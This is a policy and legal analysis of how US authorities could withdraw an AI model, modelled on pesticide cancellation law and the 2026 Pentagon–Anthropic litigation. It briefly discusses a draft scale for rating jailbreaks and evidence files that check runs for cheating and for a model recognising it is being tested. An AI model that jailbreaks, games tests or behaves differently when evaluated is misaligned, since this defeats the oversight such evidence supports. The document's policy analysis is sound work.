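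Two hypothetical cases illustrate the criteria. In the first, anyone can use a trick from a public forum to get a model to list flaws in outdated software. Free scanning tools also find these flaws. In the second, a specialist spends three months finding a way to make a model discover unknown flaws in many kinds of industrial control software, which no other available tool can do. The technique needs expert prompting and many retries, and the specialist reports it only to the developer.

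| Criterion | Forum trick | Specialist's technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None | Highest score |
| Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on | Wide | Wide |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort turns it into an attack | Easy | Hard |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Public | Secret, so zero |
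| Result | Level 0 | Probably a middle level, which assessors could raise |

The first result is sensible. The second depends on a technique staying secret. If it leaked, the model's score would jump even though the model had not changed, so an agency would need to know both the current level and the level after a leak. Adding up the points is also questionable. It makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk by roughly the same amount, because adding points then amounts to multiplying risks. Anthropic's draft includes no data showing that each point does this.

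The capability criterion carries great weight because a score of 0 on it ends the assessment. Anthropic scores a jailbreak against the tools available at the time of assessment, so one that exposed a grave flaw in 2021 would rate 0 now if every scanner detects that flaw. This is consistent with measuring only the danger a jailbreak adds. But by Anthropic's own retest, Amazon's jailbreak would also rate at or near 0, so the proposed rule would settle the company's recent dispute with the government in its own favor. The rule may still be right, but a developer should not apply it to its own model.

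Resilient Cyber raises the same conflict of interest and would prefer an independent body, such as the software-security organisation OWASP, to run the scale. The article acknowledges that its author is a founding member of the group behind OWASP's rival scoring system. It also argues that, whoever runs the scale, the criteria ignore where the model is working, although the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. As a warning, the article cites US agencies' experience with software flaws. They long set repair deadlines mainly by a severity score, but have since moved to a method that also considers whether attackers are using the flaw.

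The draft scale for rating jailbreaks would help officials and developers decide which jailbreak to fix first. It would be a poor legal trigger for withdrawal because it rates one technique at a time and covers only hacking. It cannot measure the combined effect of many minor bypasses, or cover a model that acts dangerously without being jailbroken.

### What a usable evidence file would contain

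A file that could support a withdrawal should let a competent stranger repeat the work. It would need at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, its safeguards and its settings, with the date of each test. A digital fingerprint of the weights would identify the file without revealing it.
- A specific allegation, such as help with attacks on hospital networks, and the reason to expect harm from it.
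- Complete logs of every run, including failures, with a check for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the test.
- Results with the safeguards on as well as off.
- Results for the same tasks on other available models, with the open-weight ones listed separately.
- A repeat of the main result by somebody who neither built the model nor reported the danger, and a statement of everyone's commercial interests.

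The working technique would go in a sealed annex that the developer's experts can read. The rest could be public, so that customers and rival developers can see what the case is about.

Someone has to be able to produce such a file, but IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that independent evaluators, including CAISI, currently lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. In an emergency, the first order may have to rest on the allegation, the logs and one quick comparison, with a repeat of that comparison and the remaining tests following within days.

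Version changes complicate the evidence because a product can change while keeping its name. After Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and blocked basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. If only the safeguards change, an agency needs to repeat the safeguard tests but not the capability tests, which describe the weights. If the weights change, it needs to repeat both. An agency also cannot assume that a newer model is safer. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found Fable 5.1 easier to break than Fable 5, though with a different attacking model.

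Repeating a test takes far less work than designing one. The agency could save the tests that supported its withdrawal order and run them on each new version before the developer releases it, keeping some tasks secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. If a successor appears while a case is pending, the agency can add the successor's results to the case file within days, without opening a new case.

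## Hearings, appeals and court review

Officials who build a case against a model tend to believe it. A hearing lets the developer respond, and a court can check whether the officials followed the law. No American court appears to have ruled on an order withdrawing an AI model from all users. But in 2026, two courts reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its work and reached opposite results.

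### When a hearing has to come first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law. A company that relies on it must first show that it lost something the Constitution protects. A pesticide registrant can point to its licence, which EPA can end only on grounds set by statute. An American AI developer has no licence, but it can use the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which the government owes a company due process if it damages the company's reputation and also takes away a legal right. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the doctrine to Anthropic's loss of federal work in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The June order against Fable 5 would probably qualify too, since officials publicly called Anthropic reckless and the order ended its freedom to serve foreign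 customers.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) addressed when a hearing must happen. A man whose disability benefits had stopped argued that the government owed him a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court disagreed because doctors' reports settled most such cases, he could reply in writing before the payments ended, and he would get back pay if he won a later hearing. The Court weighed three factors that judges still use: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure.

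In a model withdrawal, the private interest is large and hard to restore. A developer that wins its case after a shutdown has no equivalent of the back pay available in Eldridge. It usually cannot recover lost sales from the government, and some customers will have left for good.

Officials run a high risk of error when they must judge a technology that its developer understands better. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memorandum warning that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. According to Lin, the undisputed evidence was that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the military's systems. The government later stopped relying on the memorandum's claim. One exchange of letters would have exposed the error before anybody acted on it.

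In an emergency, the government's interest can justify acting before a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize poultry they believed was rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards. In 1950 it also allowed officials to seize a food supplement with misleading labels before a hearing. Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of an order. The Treasury can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice because the group would otherwise move it. Open-weight models pose a similar problem, because people would rush to download a model if they heard it was about to be withdrawn. With a hosted model, a day's notice would extend exposure by only a day.

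If the government imposes a ban before holding a hearing, it must hold one soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act before hearing him, but found the procedure unconstitutional because nothing guaranteed him a prompt hearing afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anybody decided whether he deserved it. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, longer than the trainer's suspension. Commerce's failure to offer a hearing afterwards was therefore a greater constitutional weakness in the June order than its decision to act first.

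### Court review of a pesticide decision

FIFRA sends a case to different courts depending on whether EPA has held a hearing.

| EPA's decision | Who may sue | Where and when | What the court asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation or suspension after a hearing | Anyone the order harms who was a party to the hearing | Court of appeals, within 60 days | Whether substantial evidence supports the order |
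| Emergency suspension before a hearing | The registrant, or another interested person with its agreement | Trial court, immediately | Whether EPA acted arbitrarily or broke the required procedure |
| Refusal to cancel or suspend, without a hearing | People whom the refusal harms | Trial court | Usually whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful |

"Substantial evidence" means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judges would have reached a different one. The court must consider the whole record, including the evidence against EPA, but the agency still has wide discretion under this test. Courts largely upheld the orders against DDT and heptachlor, although in both cases the official who heard the witnesses had recommended against EPA's position.

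A company can challenge a suspension order without waiting for the cancellation case to finish. Otherwise, a provisional ban could last for years without review by a judge. Going to court doesn't pause an order unless the court orders a pause.

### Suing an agency that will not act

People who want a product withdrawn can also go to court. The main American example is *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, the 1971 case that forced EPA to open proceedings against DDT.

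In October 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups asked the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel all uses of DDT and to suspend it in the meantime. He moved to cancel four uses, invited comments on the others and did not respond to the request for suspension. The groups sued in the D.C. Circuit. In May 1970 the court ruled in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Hardin* that people exposed to DDT could bring such a case and that the Secretary could not avoid review by staying silent, because his silence left the public exposed just as a refusal would. The court told him to decide on suspension or explain why he had not.

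A month later he refused to suspend DDT. He also issued no further cancellation notices, although he accepted that there was a substantial question about DDT's safety. The groups went back to court, and by the time the court ruled in January 1971, EPA had taken over pesticide regulation and Ruckelshaus had become the defendant.

Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote that the Secretary's own finding of a substantial question required him to issue the notices. Under the act as it then stood, a notice opened a public process in which scientists and manufacturers could argue about a product's risks and benefits, without itself condemning the product. An official who found a substantial question therefore could not weigh the benefits privately and decide that no hearing was needed.

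The court did not order a suspension, because the act left that decision to the Secretary's judgement. Bazelon approved much of the Secretary's reading of "imminent hazard". But the Secretary had not explained how he applied that reading to the evidence on DDT, so the court sent the decision back for him to give proper reasons. Judge Roger Robb dissented, complaining that the court was in effect "undertaking to manage the Department of Agriculture."

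Ruckelshaus issued the notices but again declined to suspend DDT, this time with fuller reasons. The hearing and the 1972 ban depended on those notices, though the judges themselves had not banned DDT or paused its sale. Also in 1972, Congress confirmed part of the principle by listing refusals to cancel or suspend among the decisions courts can review.

Later law has made such cases harder to win. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, unless the statute gives them a standard to apply. Under FIFRA, the Administrator now "may" issue a notice, which makes a duty to do so harder to prove. In 2024 the Court unanimously rejected a challenge by doctors who wanted tighter limits on an abortion drug, because they had not shown that its availability injured them. A group worried about AI-assisted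 cyberattacks would have the same difficulty, since it could rarely say which hospital or company would be attacked next.

A court reviewing officials' failure to act on a warning about a model would have no statute to enforce. American law contains no test for withdrawing a model, so officials who ignore such a warning violate no duty. Congress could create a duty to act, although developers might use it to harass competitors. It could limit that risk by requiring officials to answer documented petitions in writing within a fixed time. Judges could then enforce the deadline and review the reasons given without choosing which models to investigate.

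### Export controls and the narrow way into court

Congress blocked most of these routes for export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's work under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the general rules on public comment, agency hearings and court review (50 U.S.C. 4821). A developer that receives a licence requirement therefore cannot ask a judge to decide under the Administrative Procedure Act whether the order was arbitrary or whether the evidence supported it. The exemption does not apply to civil penalties.

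The argument for the exemption is that Commerce makes a great many export decisions, often using secret intelligence and weighing foreign policy, and that a shipment of chips cannot be recalled during a legal dispute. This argument is weaker for an order that also shuts down a service for Americans, as the June order did.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims, because section 4821 does not mention them and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, that Congress must speak very clearly to bar them. In June, Anthropic could have argued that the government owed it reasons and a prompt hearing. It could also have argued that the order punished it for criticising the government, but it would have needed evidence of that motive, which David Sacks denied.

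A company can also argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, but this claim is harder to win than one under ordinary review. The D.C. Circuit refused in 2022 to block trade restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company accused of using forced labour, because the company had not shown a clear enough violation of the 2018 act. In 2025 the Supreme Court called this type of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass." Anthropic's objection that Commerce had skipped the public process in section 4817 might have succeeded under ordinary review, but it would have failed under this test if Commerce's reading was wrong yet arguable.

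A Fable 5 customer did sue, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to decide.

### The Pentagon's two designations

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most of the change but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

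On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company working with the military could do business with it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk memorandum on the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation a day later.

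The Pentagon used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers sensitive military systems, and companies can challenge its use in a trial court. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing, and challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

### The San Francisco rulings

In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of 26 March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the designation under section 3252 and the two announcements. On 27 August, after the government had been complying for five months, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

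Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and given its reasons, and she did not consider this a sign of sabotage. The Pentagon could stop buying from the company at any time.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required safeguards. The act required Hegseth to decide that no milder measure would work and to discuss the alternatives in his notice to Congress, but he stated the conclusion without discussing any alternatives. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for intelligence, and Michael held a different post.

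The government's explanation had also changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of tampering in future versions. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he had told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

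The judge held that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the ban, because the government had shown no urgency. She set aside the designation, issued a permanent injunction and denied the government a seven-day pause.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty. Commanders have to know that a tool they rely on will work for any lawful task. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's order allowed, but it does not justify making a catering company with a military contract stop using Claude in its own office.

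### The Washington rulings

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay, which would have suspended the section 4713 designation while the case ran. Judges considering a stay ask whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm the government, and what the public interest requires. On 8 April the court called the legal questions "novel and difficult" but refused the stay. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quoting the order, reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court supervision of military technology during an active conflict. They expedited the case and heard argument on 19 May.

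The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 is wider than section 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore had grounds to doubt that the model would work as needed.

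Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that a department dissatisfied with a model can simply decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority replied that the Pentagon's contractors also use Claude, and that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every use, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

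Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she read it as requiring a deliberate and deceptive act. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the effect on contractors.

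| | San Francisco | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Milder measures | Hegseth had to discuss them, and did not | A clean break was reasonable |
| Notice | Due before the ban | Could follow the ban |
| Free speech | The ban punished criticism | The ban followed from a refused contract term |
| First ruling | 17 days after filing, for Anthropic | 30 days after filing, against |
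| Final ruling | 171 days after filing, for Anthropic | 200 days after filing, against |

### Where the two courts disagree

Katsas's and Lin's readings of the two statutes can both be right, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Congress left "adversary" out of the later law, which supports the majority. Henderson has the better argument about consequences. Nearly every AI company restricts what its models will do, so the Pentagon could apply the majority's definition to almost any of them.

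The courts disagreed on due process after looking at largely the same events. Section 4713 normally requires notice before a ban but lets an agency delay notice for an urgent national security interest. The majority held that the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. The Pentagon's conduct fits poorly with that urgency, since it had known about Anthropic's restrictions for months, allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, and kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban. The judges may have been reluctant to second-guess a department during a war, but the war alone does not explain why a company cannot have three days to reply to a memorandum.

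The majority added that any error in the timing was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. The company received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied to them, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the judges in July that this review was cursory and could not replace a hearing before the decision.

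Anthropic has a good point, because an official who has publicly called a decision final, as Hegseth did, will seldom reverse it. If courts treat his later refusal as proof that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, agencies have little reason to hold one. Five weeks before the Anthropic decision, the D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. It held that Hesai was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the listing became final, and that the Pentagon's failure to allow this was not harmless. Unlike Anthropic, Hesai had not been allowed to do either even afterwards.

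On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, noting that it had overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had already appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

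Neither ruling applies directly to a withdrawal, because the Pentagon was acting mainly as a customer, and a customer has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. A regulator that stops other people from using a product should have to justify itself more fully. The closest these cases came to a withdrawal was Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the announcement, but Hegseth never rescinded it, and the government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it.

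### What a statute should settle

A withdrawal law should require officials to give their reasons in writing when they issue the order and hold them to those reasons in court. Michael's two declarations show how easily a justification can change once a case begins. Officials should also list in the order the milder measures they considered and explain why each would fail. The two courts treated the same lack of explanation on that point very differently, so Congress should specify how much explanation it requires.

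Classified evidence needs its own rule, because Hesai's right covered only unclassified evidence. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled on an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, partly on classified evidence. It held that the Treasury should have pursued a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance, though it thought the failure had not changed the result. Technical experts with clearances should have access as well, because a lawyer who cannot discuss a jailbreak with an engineer will struggle to challenge the evidence about it. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months to obtain, so a small developer would need to choose from lawyers and experts whom the government had already cleared. Officials may also need less secrecy than they expect, since the Pentagon filed its entire record against Anthropic on the public docket.

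Whether an appeal pauses the order should depend on the kind of order. A pesticide stays on sale during a cancellation hearing, and the same rule would suit a permanent ban on a model that poses no urgent danger. An emergency order should stay in force during an appeal, because a pause would defeat its purpose. But the judge should be able to modify it, for example by letting a hosted model return for vetted organisations, or with its hacking-related functions disabled, while the agency finishes its case. The appeals court in the dinoseb case denied the trial judge that power, partly because judges make poor pesticide regulators. An AI statute could reduce that problem by limiting the judge to options that the agency or the developer had proposed.

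Courts also need a deadline. Lin's first ruling took 17 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, and the judge in the 2,4,5-T case needed 43 days to rule on an emergency order. The final rulings on Claude took longer than Fable 5 spent as Anthropic's latest model. In federal court, a temporary restraining order granted without notice to the other side already expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. A first emergency order against a model could expire in the same way unless a judge found the evidence good enough to continue it. The government, which can control how fast it assembles its case, would then bear the burden of delay but still have time to demonstrate the danger to a judge.

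Customers who submit evidence should be able to appeal even if the developer does not, and so should people who asked for a withdrawal and were refused without explanation. The developer may have its own reasons to settle, as Anthropic did in June, when its other government business was at stake.

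## Delay, industry litigation and re-registration

A pesticide normally stays on sale while its maker contests a cancellation, so the maker can profit from requesting a hearing even when it expects to lose.

### Why a hopeless case can pay

Suppose a product earns its maker $50 million a year in profit, and defending it costs $3 million a year in lawyers and expert witnesses. If the maker accepts the cancellation notice, sales end within weeks. If it demands a hearing, keeps selling for three years and then loses, it has earned an extra 3 × (50 − 3) = $141 million. Demanding a hearing is therefore profitable whenever a product's yearly profit exceeds the yearly legal bill, however weak the maker's case.

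If a suspension stops sales during the hearing, the same hopeless defence costs the maker $9 million and earns nothing. But a maker with a real case would still fight. If winning would bring in another $500 million over the product's life, even a 2 percent chance of success is worth more than the $9 million.

Makers also consider factors such as lawsuits from injured people or a newer product they would rather sell. Corteva, the largest maker of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, announced in 2020 that it would stop production, while EPA was still defending the chemical in court.

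The June order against Fable 5 reversed the incentive to delay. Because the ban came first, each week of argument cost Anthropic money but cost the Commerce Department very little. Hearing deadlines therefore have to bind the agency when a product is off the market and the maker when it is still on sale.

### An overloaded procedure

Contested pesticide cancellation hearings had taken more than 1,000 days on average, according to *Regulating Pesticides*, a 1993 study by the law professor Donald Hornstein. He wrote it for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The average comes from a 1977 Senate study, so it reflects a handful of large cases from the early 1970s.

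EPA tried to avoid these hearings by first examining suspect products in a Special Review, which was meant to be quicker. The review took nine years for the fungicide captan, ten for fungicides containing cadmium, and more than twelve for a group of fungicides called EBDCs. William Reilly, who ran EPA under the first President Bush, complained in 1989 that the country stops trading in a bad stock "faster than it gets rid of a bad pesticide."

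The threat of a hearing also weakened EPA in negotiations. Thomas McGarity, a former EPA lawyer whom Hornstein quotes, recalled that the agency's seven pesticide attorneys could handle at most three full-time hearings at once. His superiors pressed him to accommodate manufacturers even when that meant giving up some of the agency's aims. A company that knew this could hold out for better terms.

Much of the delay came before any hearing, while EPA waited for studies. In 1983, its first full reassessment of atrazine, one of the most heavily used weedkillers in the country, found 48 gaps in the evidence. EPA asked for 35 more studies in 1988, and a second reassessment in 1989 identified another 51 required from the makers. In November 1992, EPA was still waiting for 45 studies, and atrazine was still on sale.

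Pesticide makers faced almost no penalty for missing a data deadline. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), EPA threatened 70 suspensions for missing data in seven months of 1991 and 1992. In 53 of those cases, the company gained extra time by sending the data before the suspension took effect.

The Conference recommended fines for late or inadequate studies. It also asked Congress to consider automatic suspension of high-priority pesticides if important data were still missing on a fixed date. It wanted to replace the trial-like hearings for cancellations and suspensions with a published notice and written comments, allowing cross-examination only where a party would otherwise suffer real prejudice.

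Parts of the industry accepted simpler hearings. According to Hornstein, the pesticide manufacturers' association agreed that cancellation took too long, but wanted to keep a right to question participants. A wood preservers' group objected that manufacturers needed to cross-examine EPA's scientists. Congress kept the right to a full hearing.

The manufacturers were only partly to blame for the delays. EPA's own review found that its staff had given companies poor guidance about the studies the agency wanted, which helps explain why it rejected so many of them. Hornstein warned that suspending every product with missing data could do harm if farmers switched to something worse.

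### Chlorpyrifos: a 14-year wait for a 20-month ban

Farmers have used the pesticide chlorpyrifos on soybeans, fruit trees and vegetables. In 2006 Columbia University researchers linked exposure at home to delays in children's mental and motor development by age three. In September 2007 two campaign groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Pesticide Action Network, asked EPA to revoke all tolerances for chlorpyrifos, the legal limits on its residues in food. Nobody may sell food containing a residue that has no tolerance, so revoking a pesticide's tolerances ends its use on crops without a cancellation hearing.

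EPA had still not given a final answer in 2015, when the Ninth Circuit ordered it to decide. It proposed revoking the tolerances that autumn, but a new Administrator, Scott Pruitt, rejected the petition in March 2017. EPA did not dismiss the groups' objections until July 2019. On 29 April 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that EPA could not keep the tolerances without finding them safe. According to EPA, the court gave it 60 days to issue a final rule and ruled out public comment and further fact-finding.

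EPA revoked every tolerance in August 2021 with *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (2021), and the ban on food uses took effect the following February. The manufacturer Gharda and growers of soybeans, sugar beet and tart cherries had asked for hearings, according to EPA (2022). They pointed out that EPA had identified 11 "high-benefit" uses in 2020, but the agency refused the hearings. On 2 November 2023 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that EPA should have considered keeping those 11 uses, and struck down the whole revocation.

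In December 2024, EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) proposed revoking the tolerances for all but the 11 crops. EPA estimated that this could cut annual use by 70 percent. It planned to issue an interim decision under its regular review programme in 2026. Nineteen years after the petition, federal law still allows some uses of chlorpyrifos on food.

The informal procedure that the Administrative Conference favoured would not have prevented this delay, because EPA never held a trial-like hearing on the tolerances and most of the delay came before it made an enforceable decision. When the Ninth Circuit imposed a deadline, EPA had little time to work out a narrower rule, and the Eighth Circuit struck down the broad one. An earlier court deadline, with enough time to consider partial bans, would probably have produced a more durable result.

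### Dicamba: banned twice and approved again twice

Dicamba is an old weedkiller that can turn to vapour and drift. In 2016 the EPA approved new versions for spraying over soybeans and cotton that Monsanto had genetically engineered to survive it. Neighbouring farmers whose crops lacked this resistance soon reported damage, and university weed scientists estimated that 3.6 million acres of soybeans were damaged in 2017.

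EPA had limited the 2016 approval to two years, which should have made it easy to end, but the agency renewed it in October 2018 with extra restrictions. Farm and environmental groups had sued over the 2016 approval, but the renewal replaced it before the Ninth Circuit ruled. The court dismissed the case as moot, and the groups had to start again.

On 3 June 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the challengers and cancelled the approvals of three dicamba products. It found that EPA had understated the damage and ignored other costs, including the pressure on farmers to buy resistant seed to protect themselves. In October EPA approved dicamba again for five years. In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona struck down that approval because EPA had not given the public the required notice and chance to comment. EPA proposed a new approval in 2025 and in February 2026 approved the sprays for two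 growing seasons.

The courts removed dicamba much faster than a cancellation hearing could have, because they ruled that its approval was unlawful. They did not decide whether farmers could ever use it safely, so EPA could correct its reasoning or procedure and approve nearly the same product again. The strictness of an approval with an end date also depends on the official who decides whether to renew it.

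### Ways round the hearing

EPA often persuades a maker to give up a product or some of its uses. In 1989 doctors treated a four-year-old boy in Michigan for mercury poisoning after his family's home had been painted. The paint contained more than 900 parts per million of mercury, which manufacturers added to prevent mildew, although its registration allowed about 330. EPA began preparing an emergency suspension and cancellation hearings, but by June 1990 nearly all paint manufacturers had agreed to stop using mercury in indoor paint. Hornstein notes that an EPA official later said negotiation took months in this case, while formal action would have taken years.

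California dealt with chlorpyrifos in a similar way. The state moved to cancel the products in 2019, and their manufacturers asked for hearings. The two sides settled that October. The manufacturers agreed to end nearly all sales by February 2020, and growers had to stop using their stocks by the end of that year.

Such deals depend on what the maker will accept, and outsiders may learn of them too late to object. In 1983 the Natural Resources Defense Council sued EPA for deciding in private meetings with manufacturers whether to review their products. EPA settled and in 1985 adopted rules that opened these decisions to the public. But the rules applied to Special Reviews, and EPA started none after 1988. Hornstein suggested letting EPA negotiate in private if it announced the talks, accepted information from anyone, published a summary afterwards and took comments before finalizing the result.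 Those conditions would also have suited the June talks between Commerce and Anthropic.

A maker can also agree to terms for withdrawing its product before the product goes on sale. In 2008 EPA gave Bayer and Nichino a conditional registration for flubendiamide, a caterpillar insecticide, although it worried that a breakdown product would build up in streams and kill small animals living in the sediment. The companies promised further studies. They also agreed to request cancellation within a week of being told that EPA had concluded the product caused unreasonable harm.

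On 29 January 2016, EPA told Bayer and Nichino that their insecticide flubendiamide posed unreasonable environmental risks, and asked them to request its cancellation, as the conditions of its registration required. They refused. Bayer wanted the ordinary cancellation procedure, in which it could contest the science, but EPA used a faster one for products whose registration conditions have been broken. The judge ruled for EPA on 1 June, and the Environmental Appeals Board upheld the cancellation on 29 July.

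| Route | What the two sides argue about | Example | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cancellation hearing | Risks and benefits | DDT | 17 months from notices to final order |
| Negotiated withdrawal | What the maker will accept | Mercury in indoor paint | About nine months from the poisoning to the agreement |
| Exit agreed in advance | Whether the maker kept its promise | Flubendiamide | Six months from EPA's demand to the final order |

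Leaving the science out of the hearing makes the flubendiamide route fast, but it is also the route's main weakness. A company eager for approval may agree to almost any condition, and EPA's own conclusion then decides the case. A fairer condition would name a measurable trigger that an outside laboratory could check, such as a concentration in stream sediment. Flubendiamide had been on sale for almost eight years by the time of the hearing because EPA kept extending the registration while it considered the studies.

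### Re-registration

Congress first told EPA in 1972 to bring all existing pesticides up to modern standards by 1976. It dropped that deadline in 1978. Pesticides then contained hundreds of active ingredients, the chemicals that act against the pest, in about 50,000 products. By 1988 EPA had re-registered only five of those ingredients.

The 1988 law set out five phases and gave the companies much of the early work. In the first phase, EPA sorted the ingredients into four lists, beginning with those most common on food. In the second, companies had to tell EPA which ingredients they wanted to keep registered and which studies were missing. In the third, they summarised their old studies in a standard format and committed to filling the gaps. In the fourth, EPA reviewed the submissions and demanded whatever was still missing. In the fifth, it decided which ingredients, and then which products,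 could stay registered.

If no company offered to support an ingredient, it lost its registration without EPA having to show that it was dangerous. Companies had to pay fees towards the reviews, including a yearly charge on each product, and EPA could cancel a product without a hearing if its maker did not pay.

This removed many old products at little cost to EPA. The programme covered 613 groups of related ingredients, which EPA called cases. By the end, makers had dropped or lost 229 of them, or 37 percent. Hornstein counted 407 cases still under review in 1993, so most losses came early, before EPA had studied much of the evidence. Not all 229 were necessarily dangerous. Many sold too little to pay for new studies, and a grower of a minor crop might have lost an acceptable product.

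EPA took much longer to review the ingredients that companies wanted to keep. Each food pesticide could need more than 100 studies. Congress had aimed for about nine years, but EPA did not finish until 2008. Companies could keep selling most products during the review, so, as in a cancellation case, they had a reason to submit their studies late.

### The fifteen-year reviews

Congress has since required EPA to review every pesticide at least once every 15 years. The first deadline, for 726 cases registered before October 2007, was 1 October 2022. Days before that date, EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) reported final decisions in only 151 cases and interim decisions in another 431. Products with unfinished reviews could stay on sale. EPA blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, late data, lawsuits and a lack of resources.

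Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (April 2026) counted roughly 150 final decisions, about as many as EPA had reported three and a half years earlier. The Center is a campaign group that often sues EPA, but its count fits the agency's own figures. According to the Center, most of the finished cases concern disinfectants and other low-risk products, while the reviews of atrazine, glyphosate and paraquat remain open.

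EPA was still issuing single decisions in the final week before the deadline. On 28 September it completed its review of 4-CPA, which keeps sprouting mung beans from growing long roots, and found no risks (Aidala, 2026, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision*). To meet the deadline, EPA would have had to issue several hundred more final decisions within three days.

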